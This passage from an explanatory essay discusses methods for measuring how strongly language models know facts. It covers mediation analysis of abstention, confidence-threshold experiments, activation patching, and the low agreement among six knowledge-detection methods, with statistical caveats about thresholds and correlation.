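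Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate quantity. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67.1% of the effect of steering to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. The first figure is less informative than it looks because, with greedy decoding, the model abstains exactly when abstaining has the highest probability, so the intermediate quantity almost determines the outcome. Mediation analysis also assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both the intermediate quantity and the outcome.

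In another experiment, more relevant to degrees of knowledge, they told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Both the threshold and the model's confidence, measured beforehand, strongly affected abstention. If a model's confidence could only be 20% or 90%, raising the threshold from 30% to 80% should not change whether it abstains. But a model might also abstain more because the prompt contains a larger number, so the best evidence would be a model that starts abstaining at higher thresholds on questions it is more confident about. Confidence in an answer can also be high when the model doesn't know the fact.

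Patching copies part of a hidden state from one run into another, so it tests values that occur naturally. Researchers could take a signal's value from facts with success rates of 10%, 50% and 90%, copy each into the same question and sample many answers. If the model uses the signal as a matter of degree, the middle value should produce an intermediate success rate on that question. They would have to copy only the signal, because copying the whole hidden state would also copy the other fact's answer. If the success rate didn't change, the result would be hard to interpret, because other parts of the model may carry the same information.

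### What agreement between measures can establish

Nobody can directly observe how strongly a model knows a fact, so no experiment can check these measures against it. The number of times a fact appears in the training data measures exposure, success rates depend on the prompt, and a probe reflects whatever definition of knowledge was used to label its training examples. Simulated data can show how often a statistical test makes mistakes, but not whether the quantity it measures in a real model is knowledge. Researchers can only check whether measures with different weaknesses agree.

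Methods for testing whether a model knows an answer have often disagreed so far. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) applied six methods to the same multiple-choice questions and models. The methods used token probabilities, stated confidence, a classifier on hidden states, the model's verdict on its own answer, whether it asked for more information, and whether it chose "none of the above". On one dataset, Mistral-7B's hidden-state classifier and its requests for more information agreed on only 7% of questions. The methods based on requests for more information and on "none of the above" agreed most, on 62% to 89% of questions. Agreement between methods didn't reliably increase with model size.

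These percentages depend heavily on the threshold each method uses to separate known from unknown. Two unrelated methods that each mark 90% of questions as known will agree on 82% of them by chance. If one marks 95% as known and the other only 5%, they will agree on about 10%. Zhao and colleagues found that automatic calibration sometimes set thresholds as extreme as 0.98 or 0.01, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the thresholds. Comparing how the methods rank the questions would remove this effect.

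The methods were also unstable individually. Shuffling the answer options hardly changed the overall score of the method in which a model judges its own answer, but it substantially changed which questions the method marked as unknown. This instability limits how closely two methods can agree on individual facts.

High agreement between two measures wouldn't prove that knowledge comes in degrees either. Both measures could average 1 for known facts and −1 for absent ones, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. They would then correlate at 0.5 across equal numbers of known and absent facts, but at zero among the known facts alone, where only the noise varies.

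A more demanding test would use a third measure to select moderately known facts of similar strength, then check whether repeated answers and relearning speed still rank them in the same order. Agreement would be hard to explain if the model either knew each fact or didn't. But sorting errors could leave some known and absent facts in the same group, and popularity or ease of guessing could affect both measures, so researchers would need to control for these too.
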